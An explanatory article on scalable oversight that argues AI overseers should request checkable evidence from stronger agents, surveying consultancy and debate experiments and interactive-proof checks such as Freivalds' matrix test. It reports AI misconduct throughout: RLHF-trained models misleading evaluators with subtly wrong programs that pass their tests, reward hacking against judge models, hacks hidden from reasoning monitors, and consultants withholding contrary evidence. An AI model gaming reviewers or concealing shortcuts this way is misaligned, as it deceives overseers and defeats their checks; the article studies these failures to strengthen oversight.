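# Training AI overseers to ask for verifiable evidence from more capable agents

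## Why an explanation is not enough

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The *overseer* is the weaker party, human or AI, that must accept or reject work it could not have produced, such as a program, a proof or a research summary. The *agent* is the more capable AI system that produced the work. Research papers also call the overseer a judge or verifier, and the agent a consultant, expert or prover.

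An overseer that cannot redo an agent's work will often ask the agent to explain it, but this is a weak safeguard. If the agent is mistaken, it will explain the mistake as fluently as it explains anything else. Training may also have rewarded the agent for seeming right, and so taught it to give convincing explanations even when it is wrong. The overseer could instead ask for something it can check, such as a file it can run, a test, or a prediction of what will happen under changed conditions.

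Experiments on this problem mostly use two formats. In *consultancy*, one agent argues for an answer and the overseer questions it before giving a verdict. In *debate*, two agents argue against each other in front of the overseer. Consultancy is closer to everyday use because a user typically reviews one model's answer, as *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out. But overseers have tended to judge less accurately in consultancy than in debate when the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time.

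### Plausible, faithful, checkable

Suppose a coding agent rewrites the routine that sorts a company's customer records, and reports that the new version is twice as fast and gives the same output. The overseer, which could not have written the faster version, asks the agent why the change is safe. The agent replies that the old routine copied the whole list at every step, that the new one reuses a single block of memory, and that both compare records by the same rule, so the records must come out in the same order.

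That answer is plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use *plausibility* for how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* for how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Perhaps the agent tried a dozen edits, kept the one that ran fastest, and wrote the account about memory afterwards. The overseer would read the same paragraph either way.

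Reading an explanation more carefully does not show whether it is faithful, meaning whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge it would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

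An explanation is easier to mistake for evidence when a language model writes out its reasoning before answering. The text often reads like a derivation, but *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that it can omit factors that affected the final answer, and warns that apparent rigour can raise a reader's trust without justifying it. Researchers can test whether the written reasoning is faithful to the decision process, but only indirectly, because nobody can observe that process itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may measure different things.

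Even a perfectly faithful explanation shows only how the agent arrived at its claim, and the overseer has to determine whether the claim is true. If the agent believes that its new routine handles every list correctly but has overlooked a case, a faithful account of its reasoning will contain the same error.

*Verifiable evidence* is a response that bears directly on the claim and that the overseer can test with a procedure a false claim has a known or measured chance of failing. Zhang and colleagues describe the aim as verifiability without transparency, meaning that the overseer decides on the strength of checks, with no access to the model's internal state. In their scheme, a question that only asks for clarification does not count as evidence, though it can guide later checks. It seems right to treat explanations the same way. A skilled overseer can use the agent's remark about reusing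 a block of memory to decide where to look for a bug, and would be foolish to ignore it. The danger is in relying on the explanation alone. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024) in which a language model's explanations made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

### What training on approval rewards

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by trial and error. The model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can compute the reward exactly for a sum or a chess game, but no such program exists for much of what people want from language models. For those tasks, developers use approval as the reward, either from people (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from another AI system.

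*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains what can go wrong by distinguishing three rewards. The first is what the developers care about, such as whether a program is correct. The second is the rating a person with limited time gives. The third is an automatic imitation of that rating, which training uses because asking a person about every output would cost too much. The imitation inherits the raters' weaknesses, so if they fall for confident rhetoric, training can raise the score by making the model produce more of it.

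Some arithmetic shows how strong the pull can be. Take an agent that answers half its questions correctly, and an overseer that approves 95% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 68%. Now let the agent get better at defending wrong answers, so that the overseer approves 65% of them. Approval rises to 80%, and the agent knows nothing it did not know before. To reach 80% by being right more often, it would have to answer about 72% of the questions correctly. (The 50% and the 95% are assumptions. The other two rates are ones that Wen and colleagues measured, before and after training, in one of their experiments.)

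Those experiments covered two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. After RLHF, human approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programming task, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes, and their error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

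The programming result matters most here because those evaluators were not relying on explanations. They could write their own test cases and run the code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model produced programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators thought of. A test the overseer can run is therefore evidence only if a false claim would probably fail it, even when the agent has practiced passing tests of that kind in training.

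These were small models by present standards, and the evaluators had little time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern with a stronger model and no time limit. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. They used an answer key to track accuracy but not to train the model. Accuracy on held-out problems rose to a peak of about 73%, against 77% for a model trained on the answer key, so the model did learn some mathematics from training on the judge's approval. Then accuracy declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, because the model exploits errors in the score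 instead of doing the task. Without an answer key, a developer would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop training.

Reward hacking need not involve stating anything false. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on a proxy for quality that diverged from correctness. As this happened, the model's answers grew longer, used more citations and jargon, and persistently avoided committing to a conclusion. An overseer who takes citations as a sign of care would have approved them. The evaluation was small, with 84 held-out items, but the pattern is familiar.

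### When the account changes more than the conduct

A model that takes a shortcut often mentions it in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning might catch all this, depending on how training treats the reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training puts pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. The report accompanies *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which introduces Google's approach to safety and security for the model. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

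During that run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, which anyone monitoring the reasoning would have taken for progress. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. This estimate is rough because the figures measure different things, but it suggests that open hacks fell only modestly while silent ones roughly quadrupled.

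Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the reward. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. One small run cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that pressure on a model's account of its conduct can change the account a good deal while the conduct stays the same or gets somewhat worse.

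*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate gives the overseer more reason to trust any given piece of work, but it does not help the overseer find the cheating that remains.

### Three requests about a sorting routine

In the example of the agent with the faster sort, the overseer could ask for the benchmark script behind the claim of doubled speed instead of asking why the change is safe. It can then run the script and check what is being timed. The script might give the old routine shuffled lists and the new one lists that are already sorted, or it might stop the timer before the last step. This suspicion is reasonable. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes a test in which a model has to speed up an algorithm, as measured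 by a timing script it cannot edit, while an automated rater records how often the model cheats.

The script provides evidence about speed but little about whether the output is the same. To check the output, the overseer can ask for a randomized comparison, in which both routines sort the same randomly generated lists and a program looks for differences. If the new routine fails on a fraction *p* of such lists, it passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A routine that fails on one list in 100 passes 300 trials less than 5% of the time, while one that fails on one list in 100,000 passes them 99.7% of the time. Passing is therefore strong evidence against common faults but almost no evidence against rare ones.

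The overseer should generate the lists itself, because an agent that chooses them can avoid those on which the new routine fails. The lists should also resemble the real records. For example, two customers may share a surname, and the old routine may have kept such pairs in their original order while the new one swaps them. Comparing the routines on lists of distinct numbers would never reveal this difference.

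Third, the overseer asks the agent for a prediction. Suppose the benchmark stopped at one million records, where the old routine took 0.4 seconds and the new one 0.2. The agent must state how long each will take on ten million before anyone measures it. Good general-purpose sorting methods need time roughly proportional to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of records, so ten times the records should take about 11.7 times as long, or about 4.7 seconds for the old routine and 2.3 for the new. Actual times differ from the formula because large lists overflow the processor's fast memory, so the overseer should decide in advance how much error to accept. A routine that owed its benchmark score to stored answers for the benchmark's own lists would lose its advantage at the new size. An agent that knew this would have to predict the loss, and so disclose the trick, or make a prediction that turns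 out wrong when the routine is timed.

None of this requires the overseer to know how to write a fast sort. It has to run code, compare outputs and read a clock. Thinking of the requests is harder, and a list of good requests for sorting routines will not help much when the next piece of work is a legal memo or the analysis of an experiment. There are therefore two things to find out: whether training can teach an overseer to devise checkable requests for unfamiliar kinds of work, and whether such requests improve its verdicts, so that it accepts fewer false claims without rejecting more true ones. Success at the first would not guarantee the second, because an overseer trained to ask for tests might ask for them every time and then approve whatever passes, much as the students in the programming experiment did.

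## How well untrained overseers question a single expert

Training an overseer to ask for evidence is worthwhile only if it does better than an untrained overseer who asks whatever occurs to them. Researchers have measured how well untrained overseers do since 2023, mostly using questions with one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

### Hidden stories and verified quotes

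Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. People, mostly student debaters, stood in for future AI systems. They created a gap in knowledge by hiding a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters from the overseer, who had to answer a hard question about it. The consultant had read the story and argued for the right answer or the wrong one with equal probability. In each round the consultant could write 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotes so that the overseer knew they were verbatim. The overseer could ask anything and decided when to stop, under a scoring rule with a small penalty for each extra round.

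Overseers who questioned a single expert, or consultant, reached 74% accuracy, compared with 84% when two experts debated. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled overseers 40% of the time, which implies that overseers believed consultants who argued for the right answer about 88% of the time.

Overseers judged less accurately in consultancy than in debate, even though they saw more of the story. An average consultancy ran for 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8% of the story, while an average debate ran for 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5%. Verification guarantees that a quote appears in the story, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the consultant chooses the quotes and can usually find some support in a long story even for a wrong answer.

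Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story but replaced the human experts with GPT-4 Turbo. To make its arguments persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of each and kept the one that a model without access to the story rated most convincing. Each exchange ran for three rounds.

| Overseer and expert | Accuracy with no expert | Consultancy | Debate |
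|---|---|---|---|
| People questioning people (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| People questioning GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| People questioning GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| A language model questioning GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People questioning GPT-4 reached 80% accuracy mostly because the model lied unconvincingly. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. An unconvincing lie reveals the right answer more clearly than a weak honest argument does. The model overseer's poor result is harder to dismiss, since its 54% was only six points above what the same kind of overseer scored with no expert to question.

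### What the overseers asked for

Both teams read the transcripts that ended in a wrong verdict. The most common fault in consultancy was that the overseer could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. Michael and colleagues found this in 52% of the errors, and Khan and colleagues in 74%. The typical dishonest consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and left out those that would have refuted it. The overseer asked for contrary evidence and got none, which also happens when an honest consultant has none to give.

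Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions with their participants to discuss failures and collect advice. Asking directly for evidence supporting the other answer tended not to work, because a dishonest consultant could say the story contained none, and the overseer could not check. A consultant could also win trust by cooperating with requests that did not matter. The overseers advised one another not to believe a consultant merely for engaging with their questions.

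Other requests were more promising. An overseer could cite a quote by line number and ask the consultant to extend it, or ask for text from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned, even parts picked at random. Asking for evidence *against* the other answer made it harder for the consultant to reply that the story didn't address the question. The overseer could also describe how events might have gone if the other answer were true, and challenge the consultant to disprove that version. This made consultants search harder for evidence, and gave dishonest ones more chances to expose their own lies.

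These lessons come from participants and their effects were not measured, but there is reason to expect some of them to work. When the overseer picks the passage, the consultant loses control over which text is revealed, as the coding agent lost control over the test lists for its sorting routine. But picking at random is not enough, because a 500-character extract covers only about 1.8% of a typical story, and four random extracts have about a 7% chance of including one decisive sentence. Extending a quote is more likely to help, since the consultant may have cut it off just before text that contradicts the answer.

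Some errors were unrelated to the questions. In the human consultancies, 24% of wrong verdicts involved an overseer's own mistaken intuition and 20% involved a clear argument that the overseer missed. A verdict could have several causes. With GPT-4 Turbo as consultant, 14% of the errors came from overseers who agreed with it although it had offered no plausible evidence.

Khan and colleagues also tested how an expert's arguments affect a model overseer's accuracy, comparing experts who could only quote, only argue, or do both. In both consultancy and debate, accuracy was highest with quotes alone and lowest with arguments alone, so adding arguments to the quotes made verdicts worse. The result may depend on the task, since a few lines of text can settle many questions about a story, but it is the most direct sign in these experiments that an expert's explanations can make an overseer less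 accurate.

### More persuasion and more questions

Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the expert was by changing how many candidate arguments the model wrote before choosing one, and by letting it revise its arguments in response to criticism. Overseers became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, which is one reason researchers hope to use debate as a training method. The suggested explanation for the consultancy result is that chat models have already learned to defend correct answers well, so trying harder to persuade mostly helps them defend wrong ones. If that is right, untrained human overseers will score below 78% when they question agents that argue better.

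The questions themselves may not have helped much either. In the same study, some human overseers read a finished debate, while others could step in after each round to ask for clarification or direct the debaters to a point. Both groups were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, because questions let the overseer steer the debate towards whatever is least clear. Model overseers were less accurate when a model asked questions than when they only read the debate.

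A similar comparison for consultancy had two versions. In one, GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions and a person read the transcript and gave the verdict. In the other, a person asked the questions and gave the verdict. The results did not differ significantly. Perhaps people asked no better questions than the model, or neither set of questions mattered much.

More rounds helped model overseers in consultancy. Over up to six rounds, consultants on both sides became less persuasive, possibly because the questioning made the overseer less inclined to agree with whatever it heard. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which covered a wider range of tasks, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cut both formats from three rounds to one and found no significant difference.

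### When nothing is hidden

Hiding a story from an overseer withholds information without making the overseer less capable. A person reviewing a program, by contrast, can usually see every line and still not know whether it works. To study this gap in ability, Kenton and colleagues compared nine sets of questions. In three, the agent had an article that the overseer could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, both saw the same material. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the overseers were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

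Debate beat consultancy on every set, but it did not always beat the overseer's unaided answer. With a hidden article, all but the weakest overseer did better after a debate than alone. With nothing hidden, overseers moderately weaker than the agent gained little or nothing from debate. On the image questions, the overseer was significantly less accurate after consultancy than when it answered alone.

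So experts in the story experiments helped partly by showing the overseer text that the overseer lacked. Even a dishonest consultant had to share some of it. When the overseer already has all the material, an expert can help only by making it easier to check, and ordinary argument does not reliably do that.

### Letting the agent choose its answer

In *assigned consultancy*, the agent is told which answer to argue for, and half the time that answer is wrong. Real agents do not argue for the wrong answer that often, so this baseline may make consultancy look worse than it is. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably weak. Fabien Roger (2024) suggested *open consultancy*, in which the agent argues for the answer it prefers. To compare the two, Kenton and colleagues selected the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In these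 transcripts, the consultant was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

The complaint is right about overall accuracy. On questions with a hidden article, overseers were even more accurate in open consultancy than in the corresponding form of debate. But an overseer can score well with a mostly reliable agent just by agreeing with it, and that is close to what happened. The consultant convinced the overseer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the consultant was wrong, overseers also agreed with it more often in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy, probably because the questions a capable model gets wrong are hard. Assigned consultancy exposes overseers to more errors than they would face in practice, but those errors may be easier to catch.

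At Michael and colleagues' rates, an overseer who questions an agent accepts 88% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. If the agent is right with probability *p*, the overseer's accuracy is 0.88*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*), while always agreeing gives an accuracy of *p*. Questioning is therefore more accurate than always agreeing only when *p* is below about 0.83. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, questioning gives 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for always agreeing.

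Questioning can still be useful. Of 100 answers from such an agent, the questioner accepts four wrong ones, while someone who always agrees accepts ten. But the questioner also rejects about 11 right ones. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for a change to a hospital's dosing software, but not for a trivia question.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that people questioning a model were less accurate than the model. They gave 192 participants four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants could question a GPT-3.5 model that was right on exactly three of the four, and they knew it was usually but not always right. They also had advice on how to question it, such as asking for specific facts first, or asking about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question. Their accuracy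 rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all the model's answers.

An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results: people working with a model scored higher than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have scored higher with the model largely because they answered the questions they already knew and relied on the model for the rest. That advantage shrinks as models become able to answer more of the questions people can answer themselves.

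The transcripts do include some successful questioning. Each of the 192 participants in the 2025 experiment faced one wrong answer, and 72 of them ended up choosing the right one. In 20 of these 72 conversations, the model simply gave the right answer this time. Another 12 involved slips, outside knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. These participants found the answer through questioning, but they relied on the model contradicting itself. A model that held a consistent false belief or lied competently would give the questioner much less to find.

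### A defence or a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) updated these comparisons with newer models and stopped assigning answers to the agent. Instead, the agent wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The overseer, a weaker model, saw the problem and the solution and had to say whether the solution was correct. Sometimes it saw nothing else. In other conditions it also saw the agent's defence of the solution, or an exchange between the agent and a critic that was free to agree or disagree.

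The defence made overseers more willing to agree. On the puzzles, they accepted more correct solutions but also more wrong ones. Replacing the one-sided defence with a debate against the critic helped in three of the five agent-overseer pairings. In those three, the overseer accepted a share of wrong solutions that was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower, and the share of right ones it rejected barely changed. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit, so extra computation alone cannot explain the gain.

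The critic often supplied something the overseer could check, such as an input that makes the program fail on a programming problem, or an example that does not fit the proposed rule on a puzzle. The overseer can work through the input or compare the example with the rule, so it does not have to trust the critic.

In the two pairings where the critic did not help, it was no better than the overseer at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the overseer did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see whether the overseer had worked anything out for itself. When gpt-oss-20B judged the larger gpt-oss-120B, it had done so in 67% to 82% of the transcripts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one. It tended to report what the critic said instead of testing it. This shows that an overseer can receive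 a checkable objection and still not check it, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

The study left out questions from the overseer. Preliminary runs with one model had found that they made no significant difference to accuracy.

### Overseers who start with a belief

Overseers of real work often have prior opinions about the subject or the agent, unlike the readers of hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views on the disease and half had sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued its side over three rounds, citing sources, and the participants could question it. In consultancy the model again argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

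Accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%, and rose with debate, from 63.2% to 70.1%. Although the net change in consultancy was small, many participants changed their answers. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 51% gave it up. When they began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. Across all sessions, participants ended up siding with 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong, compared with 88% and 40% for the hidden stories. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but knowing the general topic well did not protect these overseers from being misled. Those with mainstream views fared worst, with accuracy falling from 63% to 56%. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and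 reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two topics.

*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks, can do similar damage. Someone who expects a model to be right may interpret everything it produces as support for that belief. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on surgery, law and Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half the participants also got a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

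After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The same was true of a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct verdict. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten people who did the research with no AI help also averaged 73%.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the argument. For example, one of their sample questions asks which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and one item on GPT-4's list is to check that the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". Both sentences open with the same words, so a careful overseer could look them up, confirm that GPT-4 had translated them correctly and feel reassured without learning anything about which sentence is right.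 The useful items on the list concern the one word that differs, which means "cry" in one sentence and "scream" in the other. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's items were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

The same researchers also tried to teach a model good questioning by example. They showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each participant in the first experiment and told it to imitate that person's strategy on new questions. Unaided, it got 75% of these questions right. The best example raised its score to 84.9%, but that participant had held unusually long conversations, and the gain may have come from giving the model more chances to reconsider its own answers. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 72 research records from the two most accurate people in the second experiment, both of whom had worked without AI help. The trained model did no better than GPT-4o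 did when asked directly.

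## When an answer counts as evidence

The people who caught GPT-3.5's mistakes by questioning it relied on the model contradicting itself. An overseer needs requests that will probably expose a false claim even when the agent lies consistently. Computer scientists have been designing such requests since 1985 in the theory of *interactive proofs*.

In an interactive proof, an overseer and an agent exchange messages about one fixed claim. The agent can compute far more than the overseer, but may be lying. The overseer sends challenges, checks the replies, and accepts or rejects the claim. It chooses the challenges partly at random, so the agent cannot prepare for them.

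Suppose a colour-blind overseer has two balls that look identical to it, and an agent claims that one is red and the other green. The overseer hides the balls, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The agent can see the answer if its claim is true, but if the balls are the same colour it can only guess, and the probability of guessing right ten times in a row is 1/1,024. Ten right answers are strong evidence of a difference that the overseer cannot see, even though the agent has explained nothing about colour. The coin toss must stay secret because an agent that saw it could answer correctly even if the balls were the same colour.

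A protocol has *soundness* error δ if the overseer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the agent uses, including strategies nobody has thought of. For an ordinary explanation, nobody can name a δ below 1. *Completeness* is a lower bound on the probability that the overseer accepts a true claim when the agent answers honestly. An agent that refuses to cooperate can always get a true claim rejected, so a rejection does not show that the claim was false.

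### Checking a matrix product

The standard small example of a sound check is checking a matrix product. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. Suppose an agent provides a matrix *C* and claims it is the product of *A* and *B*.

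In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the claim without recomputing the product. The overseer tosses a coin for each column of *C* and records the tosses as a list *t* of zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *t*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares that with *C* times *t*. The two results always agree if *C* is the true product, and agree with probability at most 1/2 if *C* is wrong anywhere. For the large matrices above, one check takes about three million multiplications.

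Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the agent reports a matrix *C* whose last entry is 21 instead of 20. With *t* = (0, 1), the overseer multiplies *t* by *B* and then by *A* to get (10, 20), but multiplying *t* by *C* gives (10, 21), which exposes the error. With *t* = (1, 0), both calculations give (4, 10), because the zero cancels the second column, where the error is. Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

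The same reasoning covers matrices of any size. Let *D* be the difference between the true product and *C*, and suppose *D* has a nonzero entry in row *j* and column *k*. The check can pass only if row *j* of *D* multiplied by *t* is zero. If every coin toss except the one for column *k* is held fixed, changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the total by the nonzero entry, so the total cannot be zero both times. At least one of the two outcomes therefore exposes the error, so the check catches it at least half the time.

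Each new check needs new coin tosses. A wrong product passes five error-free checks with probability at most 1/32, and passes 20 with probability below one in a million. The agent must hand over *C* before the overseer tosses the coins. If the agent knew that *t* would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of *C* and still pass the check.

Multiplying two matrices also takes more steps than checking the product. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the check takes a number of steps proportional to *n*², which is about the effort of writing the entries down. The fastest possible multiplication method takes about *n*^2.25 steps, so the check takes a smaller fraction of the steps needed to multiply as matrices grow. OpenAI proved this limit in November 2026 and formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4,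 OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the result. For decades, many researchers had expected that somebody would find a way to multiply matrices almost as fast as the check.

### From passed checks to a verdict

Freivalds' guarantee assumes that the overseer never miscalculates. Zhang and colleagues worked out how a person who makes mistakes can combine many checks into a verdict. Before the review, the overseer fixes the claim, the records it refers to, the highest tolerable probability δ of accepting a false claim, and the most rounds they can manage. In each round, the overseer makes a request, the agent responds, and the overseer examines the response.

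A *clarification round* uses up one of these rounds but adds nothing to the case for accepting. In an *evidence round*, the overseer runs a check with a known *false-pass bound* *q*, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the check is done correctly. The bound must hold however the agent answers.

For Freivalds' check, *q* is 1/2. For a proof assistant such as Lean, *q* is essentially zero, although the formal statement may not match the original claim in ordinary language. A trained model could also check answers, but good average accuracy would not give a value for *q*, because an agent could look for errors that the model reliably misses.

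Next comes the overseer's own reliability. Let *c* be a lower limit on the probability that the overseer carries out a check correctly. A false claim is sure to fail only if the overseer makes no mistake *and* the check happens to catch the error, which has a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*). Zhang and colleagues assume the worst about everything else, so that every botched check counts as a pass. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

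1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

With Freivalds' check and an overseer who is right 90% of the time, this comes to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The overseer keeps a running score, the *evidence value*, which starts at 1. After each passed check, it divides the score by the bound for that round, so the score rises more when a false claim would be less likely to pass. The overseer accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects if a check fails or the rounds run out first. If δ, the limit on false acceptance, is 5%, the threshold is 20.

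| Freivalds checks passed | Evidence value if *c* = 1 | Evidence value if *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 36.1 |

An overseer who never makes mistakes can accept after five checks. An overseer who is 90% reliable needs a sixth, because five passes fall just short of the required 20. One extra check is enough to make up for this fairly high error rate because each check catches so much when the overseer does it properly.

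The rule limits how many false claims the overseer accepts, but the share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how often the agent is wrong. An evidence value of 20 therefore doesn't mean that a claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose 900 of an agent's 1,000 claims are false. With the six-check review, the overseer would accept, on average, at most about 25 of them, since 0.55^6 is 2.8%. But if it accepted only 53 of the 100 true claims, about a third of the accepted claims could be false.

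### Why adapting does not help the agent

An agent can learn from the conversation which kinds of request the overseer tends to make, or save its most misleading answer for when the overseer seems less careful. The guarantee still holds, and the argument for it resembles one about gambling.

The evidence value equals the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets all of it each round that the next check will pass. When the false-pass bound for a round is 0.55, a win multiplies the money by 1/0.55 and a loss reduces it to zero. If the claim is false, the gambler wins with probability at most 0.55, so on average the gambler has no more money after the round than before it. This is true of every round, whatever happened earlier, as long as the bound of 0.55 still applies.

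The gambler's average holdings therefore never rise above £1. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches £20, and let *P* be the probability of getting that far. The average is then at least £20*P*, because the gambler holds at least £20 in a fraction *P* of cases and never less than zero in the others. Since the average is at most £1, *P* is at most 5%. The chance that the overseer ever accepts the false claim is likewise at most 5%.

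The argument needs a bound that remains valid after every possible conversation. Freivalds' check meets this condition, apart from the overseer's mistakes, because the matrices cannot change and the agent cannot influence the next coin tosses. The rounds do not have to be independent, and the argument holds no matter when the overseer stops. The overseer can therefore look at the score after every check and accept as soon as it reaches 20, which would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

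The condition is harder to meet for *c*. An agent could present accurate answers in a way that is easy to misread, which would lower the overseer's reliability just when it mattered. So if reviewers in a trial carried out a check correctly 90% of the time on average, the overseer could not simply set *c* to 0.9. Nobody has measured whether people can perform such checks reliably enough. Zhang and colleagues' simulations, which used language models in both roles, do not settle this because the verifier model ran no prescribed checks.

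The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If the agent can revise and resubmit rejected work, each submission is another chance for a wrong claim to be accepted. If that chance is 5% each time, an agent that is always wrong has about an even chance of at least one acceptance in 14 independent attempts. This matters during training, when an agent may produce thousands of answers to similar questions and learn from the ones that are approved.

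### One conflict among 100 requirements

Few claims have a check as good as Freivalds'. Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that an agent has drawn up and claims is free of conflicts. An organizer notices that Lee is listed for both a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. These two entries are enough to reject the schedule. Accepting it takes more work, because confirming that one requirement is met doesn't show that the others are.

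The organizer can turn the claim into a complete list of requirements. With ten sessions, there are ten requirements about whether the speakers and rooms are available. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions also needs one check for a shared room and another for a shared speaker, which brings the total to 100 requirements. The organizer writes the list before talking to the agent, so nothing the agent says can change it.

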